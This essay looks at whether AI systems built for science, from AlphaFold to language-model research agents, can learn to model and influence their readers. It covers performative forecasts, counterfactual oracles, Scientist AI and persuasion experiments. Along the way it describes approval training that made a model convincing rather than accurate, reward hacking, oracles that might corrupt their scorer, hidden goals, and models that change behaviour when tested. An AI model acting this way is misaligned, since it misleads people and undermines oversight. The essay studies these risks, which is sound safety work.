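Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a way to build such a system, which he calls STEM AI. Developers would train the system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else. Without a detailed model of humans, the system should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger gives protein folding as an example of a purely scientific problem whose solution could bring enormous economic benefits.

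He also describes several weaknesses. If developers pushed performance to the limit, the best STEM AI would probably have goals that brought it into conflict with people, because resources and control are useful for almost any goal. Even a model that considered only scientific problems might create another model that considered other things. Nobody knew whether training on science alone would keep up with other methods, and many jobs that people want AI to do are not scientific. A STEM AI also could not help make other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people, so it might speed up the technology needed to build dangerous AI without making that AI safer.

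Most of these weaknesses concern systems far more general than AlphaFold, which cannot create other models or pursue resources. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein data alone, as the proposal requires. Confirming that the network contains only information about proteins would still require inspecting it, and researchers have only recently begun to inspect systems of this kind.

### Why human models are hard to keep out

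Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even an abstract task contains some information about the people who set it. Later work shows that chemistry data can contain a lot of it. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a program to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors a molecule came from, using only its structure. The right author was among the program's top five guesses 60% of the time, compared with 0.15% when guesses were based only on how often each author appeared. Chemists have favourite building blocks and targets, and the program learned to recognise them.

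Blevins and Quigley then had a second program predict whether the molecule would be active against a protein, given only the author guesses and the protein's name. It did almost exactly as well as a program given the molecule's structure. They conclude that a model can do well on this test by learning "the sociology of the dataset". But they also found that the author guesses preserve much of the molecule's structure, which weakens the result a little because the second program had some chemistry to work with.

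Protein data has similar traces. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied the experimental structures in AlphaFold's training data, has more entries for some protein families because particular laboratories were interested in them or they are drug targets, according to *Prop3D*. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Researchers usually create the negative examples by pairing proteins at random, which mostly gives pairs from different species. Proteins known to interact nearly always come from the same species, and the programs learned to use this difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.71 to 0.23 when every negative example came from a single species. Hallee and colleagues suspect that social trends in which proteins people study could mislead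 models in the same way.

All of this is information about the people who produced the data. It might help a system predict what a chemist will work on next, but it is little help in predicting what would convince her to skip a test. A purely scientific data set may therefore still contain some information about people, but that information is far from a useful model of a reader.

A system without a model of humans is also less useful. It can't work out what someone meant by a vague request, so people have to specify the task completely, and they usually leave out something they care about. This matters little in structure prediction, where the distance from the true atomic positions covers most of what biologists want. It would matter much more for a system that proposes research directions, because whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends partly on what other scientists want to know.

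The hardest objection to answer is that human oversight itself teaches a system about people. In the conversation with Garrabrant, Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a physics system should model them very little however its developers trained it. He then accepted that the kind of feedback matters too. If people grade only the results, such as whether a calculation matches an experiment, the system learns little about them, but if they also grade its reasoning, it learns what they consider good reasoning. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that feedback on reasoning would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but would give a sales system, which needs to know about people anyway, only 1% more.

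Developers therefore have to choose between two risks. A system that gets no feedback on its reasoning has to discover for itself how to reason, and may do so in ways nobody understands, while a system that gets this feedback learns about the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to make the second risk acceptable, and thought the route without human models was unlikely to work. Garrabrant was not confident about either route and wanted researchers to pursue both. Shah also thought STEM AI would be safer only up to a point, because a system far more intelligent than people, if it had goals, would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

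### Whether skill at science brings skill with people

Even if developers keep information about people out of the data, a system might become good at handling them as a by-product of becoming good at science. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in their 2021 conversation.

Ngo argued that a system learns the skills its training requires. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete among other people, and hardly at all to do science. A system trained on science could therefore become much better than people at science while remaining poor at pursuing goals in the world. For example, it might lack a long memory if nothing in its training required one.

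Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems, making stone axes and manipulating people all draw on the same general abilities. He said they were like driving a red car and driving a blue one, in that nobody could build a system that was very good at one and incapable of the other. In his view, people who think scientific skill can be separated from dangerous skill don't understand how much the two have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance could also lead people to make the opposite mistake and treat separate abilities as one. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see can also hear.

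He conceded that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of proof patterns and searching through them, and that this might be safe if the output was a proof that a machine could check. Science worried him more, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He also conceded that a system that only analyses observations it had no part in causing might be less dangerous than active science, though he considered it more dangerous than mathematics.

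Yudkowsky did not find this very reassuring, because he wanted an AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and he didn't think such limited systems could. A biologist deciding whether to trust a protein structure doesn't need AlphaFold to do that, so the concessions matter more to her. AlphaFold fits them well, because its training data ultimately come from experiments people carried out before it existed, and it plans no experiments of its own.

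Narrow predictors have so far behaved as Ngo expected. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any person could by hand, and it has shown no sign of skill with people. But Yudkowsky had already conceded that pattern recognition alone might be fairly safe, so AlphaFold's record doesn't settle the dispute.

AlphaGeometry, a theorem prover that Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, learned from computer-generated proofs and solved olympiad geometry problems. It was close to a small STEM AI. AlphaProof, announced later that year, started from a pretrained language model. By 2025, general-purpose language models were solving olympiad problems in ordinary prose, and they have since gone much further. These models can also write persuasively, but they learned that from human text, so their persuasiveness isn't evidence that a model could learn to persuade from mathematics alone.

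Shah had predicted that learning to reason from people would be much easier than discovering it from scratch, and developers have mostly chosen to have systems learn from people. Research agents start with a language model that has already learned about people, so the question of whether scientific skill would eventually give them a model of humans hardly arises. It is still disputed for systems trained only on science. A decisive test would require such a system to have very general scientific ability, and AlphaFold is much too narrow.

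### What researchers have found inside protein models

If Garrabrant is right that thinking about people looks different from thinking about physics, researchers should be able to check a structure predictor for thinking about people by examining its internal activity. Several groups examined such models in 2025 and 2026, but they were looking for biology.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's activity using a large dictionary of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then label each feature according to what activates it. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Structure, Not Sequence* to ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from a single amino-acid sequence. ESMFold contains a "protein language model", which learned from amino-acid sequences and never from human text.

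They labelled 8,567 features. In the part of the network that represents pairs of amino acids, 91% were geometric, such as two amino acids being in contact or two strands lying side by side. The part that represents single amino acids had more varied features, including some for individual types of amino acid. They also traced how features at one stage affect features at the next, and known biochemistry supported about 73% of these links.

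Labels alone don't show that a network uses a feature, so Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, changed the internal activity of three networks and observed the effect on the predicted structure. The networks were ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. In one experiment, they shifted the activity as if two neighbouring helices in a protein had opposite electric charges, without changing the sequence. The networks often folded that region into a hairpin, a shape in which two strands lie next to each other. When they shifted the activity as if both strands of an existing hairpin had the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart. These changes worked in the early stages of the computation. In the later stages, the networks mainly used distances and contacts.

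Other catalogues look similar. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from another protein language model. GPT-5 annotated these features with categories such as binding sites and structural motifs. *PairSAE* (2026) recovered interpretable features from Boltz-2.

None of the reported features concerns people, but these methods would probably have missed one that did. Liu, Fan and colleagues used a language model to label the single-amino-acid features. It had to place each feature in one of seven biological categories, and it saw only biological information about where the feature was active. A feature that tracked one laboratory's habits would therefore have received a biological label. The dictionaries for that part of the network also left 10% to 14% of the variation in its activity unexplained. *Towards Interpretable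 Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that two autoencoders can learn different features from the same data.

The experiments show that chemistry and geometry drive much of the folding, which is reassuring, but the stronger reason to doubt that AlphaFold has a useful model of people is that its training data contained so little to build one from. Researchers could test this by adapting Blevins and Quigley's method. They would train a simple classifier to guess from a predictor's internal activity which laboratory had determined a structure, and compare it with one given only the sequence. If the first did much better, the predictor would have learned something about people.

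### Structure predictors built on language models

The argument from training data fails when the predictor is a chatbot. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) took Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, and trained small additions to its weights so that it could predict how proteins fold. Its average accuracy on one standard benchmark was 0.840 out of 1, slightly above the 0.832 of SimpleFold, a specialised system with about as many trained parameters.

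RumiFold therefore contains a human model, but its design limits how that model can affect the coordinates. The network first processes the protein twice, without the user's question, and produces the structure. It reads the question only afterwards, and nothing from the question can flow back into the structure. A hopeful chemist and a sceptical one will get the same coordinates for the same protein. The written answers are produced after the network reads the question, so they can differ between the two chemists.

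That barrier is a design choice, and other developers may not keep it. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also trained a language model to output structures. They want its reasoning in language to influence the structures it predicts, but they have not yet done this. There are good scientific reasons to try, since a biologist may know things about a protein that its sequence doesn't reveal. But doing so would also let the wording of a request affect the coordinates. *Trion-1* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, represents sequence, structure and ordinary language in one shared set of symbols.

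These systems also provide some evidence on Yudkowsky's comparison with cars. Lu, Bau and Jin found that the parts of RumiFold that track contacts between amino acids overlap with parts that the original chat model used to match repeated words. Machinery for text was evidently useful for proteins, which supports the idea that different skills can share a mechanism. But matching repeated items is far simpler than knowing how to manipulate someone. In Calpha, training on proteins lowered the model's score on general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, so becoming better at folding did not make it better at everything else.

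RumiFold also shows that an audit can lose its independence even if the system has no model of its readers. Its training penalises unrealistic bond lengths and overlapping atoms, so its wrong structures will tend to look like well-formed proteins too. A biologist who checks only whether a structure looks physically reasonable is applying a test the system was trained to pass. In terms of the Bayes example, *f* is high for that check.

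### What to ask about the training data

A research agent almost certainly has some information about its readers. Removing the obviously persuasive text from its language model's training data would not change that, because scientific papers are themselves arguments addressed to sceptical readers. How much information the agent has about a particular reader depends largely on what it can see while it runs.

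For other systems, an evaluator can get a good idea of what the system knows about its readers by asking a few questions. The answers for the research agent describe common practice and will differ between products.

| Question | AlphaFold 2 | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did any part of the network learn from human writing? | No | Yes |
| Do the data include people's ratings or choices? | No ratings, but biologists chose which proteins to study | Yes, often including ratings of its own answers |
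| Can a classifier tell who produced the data? | Perhaps, to some extent | Often, from style and subject |
| Did people grade the system's reasoning? | No. Training compared structures with known ones | Often |
| Do the data record how readers responded to earlier outputs? | No, though they include an earlier network's predictions | Yes, if developers train on users' conversations |
| What can the system learn about the reader while it runs? | Which protein they submitted | Whatever is in the question, the files and the earlier conversation |

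The first question has to cover every stage of training. A developer could truthfully say that RumiFold's folding data contains only protein structures, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss that the system was built on a chat model. The third question calls for an experiment. Blevins and Quigley recommend that developers check how well a program does when given only the source of each item, and that they test their system on data from authors who were absent from its training. If the system does much worse on the new authors, it was probably relying on the habits of the authors in its training data.

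## Whether anything in training rewards influence

A system may know a lot about its readers without ever using that knowledge to influence them. The selection assumption requires something that favours outputs for their effect on readers, and training is the first place to look for it. An evaluator can ask whether the score that training improves would change if people's beliefs or actions changed.

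### Scores that readers can and cannot change

Nothing in AlphaFold 2's training rewards influence on people. Its loss compares predicted atom positions with structures that laboratories had solved before training began, and it doesn't depend on how a biologist would react to the prediction. The training data also included some of an earlier network's predictions, but nobody's reaction determined which ones. Within a training run, an output can't improve its score by influencing a person, so the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe is absent.

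If biologists use a network's predicted structure to help interpret an experiment and then deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a later version of the network may train partly on data that the earlier one influenced. This could preserve an error for years. Whether it could also reward influence depends on how developers use the new data, and the mathematics of forecasting helps explain why.

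Readers have almost as little effect on a theorem prover's reward if the prover earns it when a proof checker accepts a proof. The checker applies the same rules whether a proof is elegant or ugly. Training might still teach the prover to exploit a bug in the checker or a badly written formal statement, but neither requires influencing people. People's reactions would affect the reward only if developers also rewarded proofs that mathematicians found clear or interesting.

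A research agent's language model goes through several kinds of training, and whether influence is rewarded depends on the kind. Next-word prediction uses text that people have already written, so nobody's reaction to the model changes the score. But many of those people wrote to persuade, and a model that learns to imitate them acquires forms of argument they chose for their effect. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that imitating human writing plausibly leads to imitating human drives. When a program marks the model's work, the reward depends on the program. When people rate the work, their reaction is the reward, so the selection assumption holds almost by definition.

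### What training on approval did

In 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models by deliberately using rewards that were easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues used standard training methods and called the result "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended". On the programming task, the model's code also became harder to read, which makes errors harder to find.

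Training can reward influence without anyone intending it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy rises to 60%, approval rises by 4.9 percentage points. If its accuracy stays at 50% but raters approve 51% of its wrong answers, approval rises by 5 points. The two changes earn almost the same reward, so training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn, which on hard questions is often making wrong answers sound right.

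Wen and colleagues also found that detecting deliberately trained deception is a poor test of whether a method can catch unintended deception. A laboratory that tests its detector on a model trained to mislead may therefore trust the detector too much on ordinary models.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the mechanism remains, and later researchers have tried to weaken it. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight so that ratings can reflect how an answer would turn out as well as how it looks at first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which an AI provides the feedback, and reports less reward hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. In both approaches, the reward still comes from a judge, though a better-informed one.

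### When a forecast changes the outcome

Developers might try to avoid the problem by scoring a system against what happens. That works for protein structures, because a protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts. It can fail for forecasts that people act on, because their actions can change the outcome.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A self-fulfilling prediction becomes true because people act on it.

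Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use, which gives two definitions of a good model. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data that its own use produces. If predictions do not affect the data, the two are the same.

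Forecasters often rely on proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give a forecaster the best expected score for stating their true belief. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models. But the guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly.

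Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a line of research will succeed within five years, and funders follow its advice. If it states a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

The squared error is (1 − *p*)² if the research succeeds and *p*² if it fails. The expected error is therefore

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once people have read it, because the probability then becomes 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. But this forecast has an expected error of 0.25, the highest possible. The system gets the lowest expected error, 0.20, by forecasting 0% or 100%, although the true probability is then 20% or 80%.

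The error has two parts, *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the event is, and (*p* − *q*)², which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. At a forecast of 50%, the parts are 0.25 and 0. At 100%, they are 0.16 and 0.04. The extreme forecast adds 0.04 to the error by being inaccurate but removes 0.09 by making the event more predictable. The score also does not favor making the research likely to succeed over making it likely to fail.

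*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) simulated a family of linear cases that includes this one. The 0.6 measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. The accurate forecast, still 50%, scores worst when this number is between 0.5 and 1, and best when it is below 0.5. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same problem in a more general setting, where methods that look for a stable model can end at the one with the highest error.

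Even when influence is weak, an honest forecast usually does not score best. Suppose the accurate forecast is 30% and the influence is only 0.2. Stating about 23% then gives the lowest expected error, even though the true probability would be about 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that is short of certainty is almost never exactly accurate. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

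A different scoring formula can help with yes-or-no questions. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rules make the forecast that scores best as close to accurate as desired. However, the stakes under these rules vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily good accuracy.

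### Why the method of training matters

Training on the same squared error can produce very different behaviour, depending on whether the training treats outcomes as fixed. Suppose developers start with a forecast of 90% in the research example. They observe that 74% of such projects succeed, and retrain the system to forecast 74%. The success rate falls to about 64%, then to 59% after the next round, and eventually settles at 50%. Each round trains the system to match the observed success rate, without rewarding it for changing that rate.

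Now suppose the developers release many versions and keep the one with the lowest error after people have acted on its forecasts. This procedure favours versions that forecast 0% or 100%, even though these developers, like the other team, can truthfully say they train for accuracy.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence is not too strong. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes repeated retraining as the foundational way to reach stability, though it lists refinements that slow the retraining to prevent large jumps. The same reasoning applies to the loop between successive structure predictors. As long as each new network is trained only to fit the archive, influence on the archive can carry errors forward, but training does not reward the network for that influence.

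An accurate forecast can still be harmful. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI says *p*, the true probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The three accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining leads to 10% from any starting point below 60% and to 90% from any starting point above it. Nothing in the method favors the outcome where the bank stays solvent. Squared error doesn't either, since its expected value is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%.

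A good forecasting record would not reveal whether a scientific AI had influenced the outcomes it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. This matters for a scientific AI's forecasts about what scientists will do or achieve. If an agent says that a drug target is hopeless and everyone abandons it, the absence of a drug ten years later is weak evidence that the agent was right.

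### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

People ask the oracle for a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and it produces an answer *o*. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually, the oracle receives no reward and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated program waits until the true value of *F* is known and scores the answer. The reward is

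*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ₑ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Only the erased episodes can affect the expected reward, and in those episodes the answer cannot influence people. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn nothing, since people see answers only in episodes where the reward is already zero.

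One experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6, while a forecast of 10.5 would have fulfilled itself. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when people did, because it had learned to predict what profits would be without its influence.

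The main practical drawback is that people receive a forecast that is accurate for a world in which they never saw the oracle's answer. The answer is also useful only if someone finds out the truth after an erasure. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must run the trial even when the oracle's advice was erased before they saw it. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred.

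Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automated scorer cannot be manipulated. A capable oracle might find an output that corrupts the scoring program or changes its record of the true value, and people cannot check the answer for such an attack because it is erased. Limiting the answer to a single number and scoring it with a very simple program would leave much less room for an attack. That is feasible for a measurement in chemistry but hard for a research report.

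The counterfactual oracle design can fail when there are several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's.

In the research example, suppose the chance of success is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. A lone counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%, and its forecast raises the true chance to 38%. With two oracles, each trains on cases where people read the other's forecast, so each learns to forecast 20% plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both rules hold only when both forecasts are 50%, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid. The companies could prevent this by erasing all the forecasts at the same time, but they would have to cooperate. People can also cause the problem with a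 single oracle by asking the same question again whenever an answer is erased.

The design also fails if the oracle cares about more than the current question. An oracle with goals that span episodes might accept zero reward now and use the answer people read to get easier questions later. Armstrong and O'Rourke require each task to be self-contained, but it is hard to confirm that a trained network treats tasks that way.

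A structure predictor gets most of the benefit of a counterfactual oracle without needing one, because its answers cannot affect structures that laboratories have already solved. The oracle is more useful for questions about the future, where old data may no longer apply and new outcomes may already reflect the system's influence.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio proposed a Scientist AI that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposal needed an account of how training could avoid creating such goals, which Bengio and colleagues gave in July 2026. Its central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a system's outputs never feed back into what training rewards or selects.

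The predictor would learn from a fixed set of statements. Each is either a result established directly, such as by measurement or proof, or a record that someone made a claim. "The compound is safe" would usually go into the data as "this company said in 2024 that the compound is safe". The predictor treats the compound's safety as an unknown fact that might help explain why the company said so. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given the data and the starting assumptions.

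Under consequence-invariance, the predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, such as when a user asks what would happen if it published a certain forecast. But training must not favour one version of the predictor because publishing its answers would have better or worse effects. Developers may record those effects and add them to the data for a later training run, as the retraining team did in the research example. They must not choose between saved versions by comparing the versions' errors after deployment, which is what the other team did.

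For self-fulfilling predictions, a separate program searches for a forecast that remains accurate after its release. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit. In the bank example, developers could set it to choose the 10% forecast because fewer people would be harmed. Somebody still has to make that value judgement, but does so openly. Another program, the guardrail, withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

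The main result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much added risk even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far they are from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million.

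The proof takes only a few lines if one assumes that *C* exists, so the main question is whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 safety-critical turns each, with the guardrail misjudging every turn. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors.

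The argument about *C* is more convincing than the one about *R*, because training on approval does contain such a signal and Wen and colleagues saw its effects. The figure for *R* depends heavily on an assumption of independence, which Bengio and colleagues make only for illustration. If a single flaw, such as a failure to recognise gradual psychological harm, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

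The result also requires that the starting assumptions and the data have not been engineered to steer the outcome, and that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail be safe enough. It does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The numerical argument covers only harms that require the guardrail to make many misjudgements or very large ones. This further restriction matters especially for science, where a design for a material with one hidden defect might cause harm without either. Consequence-invariant training would still remove the reward for hiding the defect, but the numerical argument would add little reassurance.

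So far this is a set of requirements for a system, and some parts, such as the method for labelling claims, have no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model, so current research agents don't qualify. AlphaFold 2 comes much closer to the central requirement, since its training loss depends only on structures. Fully meeting that requirement also depends on how the developers choose which version to release.

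### Selection by developers

Developers rarely release the first network they train. They compare versions, discard some and adjust the next experiment based on what they liked. If they keep the version whose reports impress their colleagues, they have selected for an effect on readers, even if the training loss never rewarded that effect.

This kind of selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from ratings can make thousands of small adjustments, each guided by approval. If developers instead choose one of ten independently trained versions, they can make a rare dangerous trait at most ten times as likely. For a trait found in one version in a million, the probability is still at most one in a hundred thousand. If the developers then build ten variants of the chosen version and choose again, the limit rises to a hundredfold increase, and a third round raises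 it to a thousandfold.

Small selection effects are most plausible where the trait is common and easy to produce. Overconfidence is a good example. Suppose two structure predictors are equally accurate, but one gives slightly higher confidence scores. Its users may find it more helpful, and its developers may prefer it for the same reason. No network needs a model of biologists for that to happen. A rule fixed in advance, such as choosing by accuracy and calibration on structures that nobody has yet published, would remove most of the pressure. (Calibration means that the stated confidence matches how often or how closely the predictions turn out to be right.)

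Customers also select which agents stay in use. If laboratories stop paying for agents that report disappointing results, the more agreeable ones will remain. A developer can therefore respond to user satisfaction through sales even if its training code doesn't include it.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

A system might still seek influence even if training does not reward it. Training selects a network for its behaviour on the training examples, and networks with different internal aims can behave identically on them.

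Rubi and Johannes develop this worry for an oracle trained on past data. No training example contains an outcome that the oracle affected, so the data do not show whether it should predict the world with or without its own influence. The data also fit both an oracle that optimises only for accuracy on the current question and one that optimises for accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. The second might try to bring about many easy questions. An oracle that optimises for the lowest total error might try to prevent further questions.

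Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to expect honesty. Any forecaster has to estimate the probabilities, and an honest one then reports them. A forecaster that maximises its score has to do a further calculation to decide what to report, which doesn't improve its score on past data. Training may therefore favour the simpler policy. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many oracles would learn to consider each question separately, but they know of no way to ensure this. They offer no experiments to test their argument.

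Bengio and colleagues respond to the same worry by arguing that a predictor with a hidden goal would have to coordinate its mistakes, making the right ones at the right times while remaining accurate elsewhere, and that few networks would do this by accident. This argument is weaker if one internal goal could produce all the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations.

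The evidence against hidden goals in narrow structure predictors is fairly strong. The two kinds of oracle that Rubi and Johannes describe differ only when a prediction can change something relevant to the oracle's objective, and a prediction cannot change how a protein folds. AlphaFold 2 also handles each protein separately and keeps no memory of earlier users, so it has nowhere to store progress on a plan. The experiments on related networks found that they use chemistry and geometry, but would probably have missed a goal that was rarely active.

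The evidence in favour comes from other kinds of AI system. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases of deception and self-preservation, including language models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. These cases show that such behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. But language models learned from text full of people pursuing goals, and many were also rewarded for what they achieved. To apply the finding to AlphaFold, we would need a reason to think that learning to predict the positions of atoms would produce a goal that concerns people.

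Good predictions cannot completely rule out a dormant goal, because an accurate network with one would look the same as an accurate network without one. In a structure predictor, such a goal has no known cause and no observed example. It is harder to rule out in a research agent, because the agent's training includes human goals to imitate and rewards for success, and the agent may keep notes from one day's work to the next.

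## What experiments show about persuasion by text

An output that training has selected for its effect on readers has no effect unless they accept it and act on it (the uptake assumption). Many experiments have tested how much AI-written text changes people's minds. Nearly all of them recruited members of the public, and most asked about politics, so they are better evidence about readers in general than about chemists reading chemistry reports.

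### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard design, participants rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigns each participant either to an AI that tries to change their view or to a control group, whose members usually talk to an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between their final ratings is probably due to the persuasion. If the final ratings average 61 in the persuasion group and 52 in the control group, the effect is 9 percentage points. Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary changes in people's answers for the effect of persuasion.

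An average effect doesn't show how many people would decide differently. Suppose scientists start an experiment when they are at least 70% confident that it will work. If their confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, raising everyone's confidence by 10 points increases the share who start from 30% to 40%. If nearly all of them are at 65%, the same rise makes nearly all of them start. So none of the effects below can be used directly as the value for uptake in the product formula.

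Researchers also pay participants, and they usually instruct the AI to persuade them. The results therefore show what a model can do when it is told to persuade people who have agreed to give it their attention, but not how often a research agent would try to persuade anyone.

### What made models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

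Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training added about 1.8 points. Later training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points, about the gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

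To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained one model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. A second model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a program sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This method deliberately combines a model of people with selection for an effect on readers. It added 2.3 points for models with public weights, and raised a small one from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Selection therefore increased uptake, as the earlier calculation assumed, but only modestly. Choosing the best of a dozen drafts is a much weaker intervention than reinforcement learning, which can change everything a model writes.

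Information about the individual reader made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, politics and other details. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. A system may therefore need only a general idea of what convinces people.

The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the bare instruction.

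### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations to see why facts worked. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and 75% among models that companies had trained.

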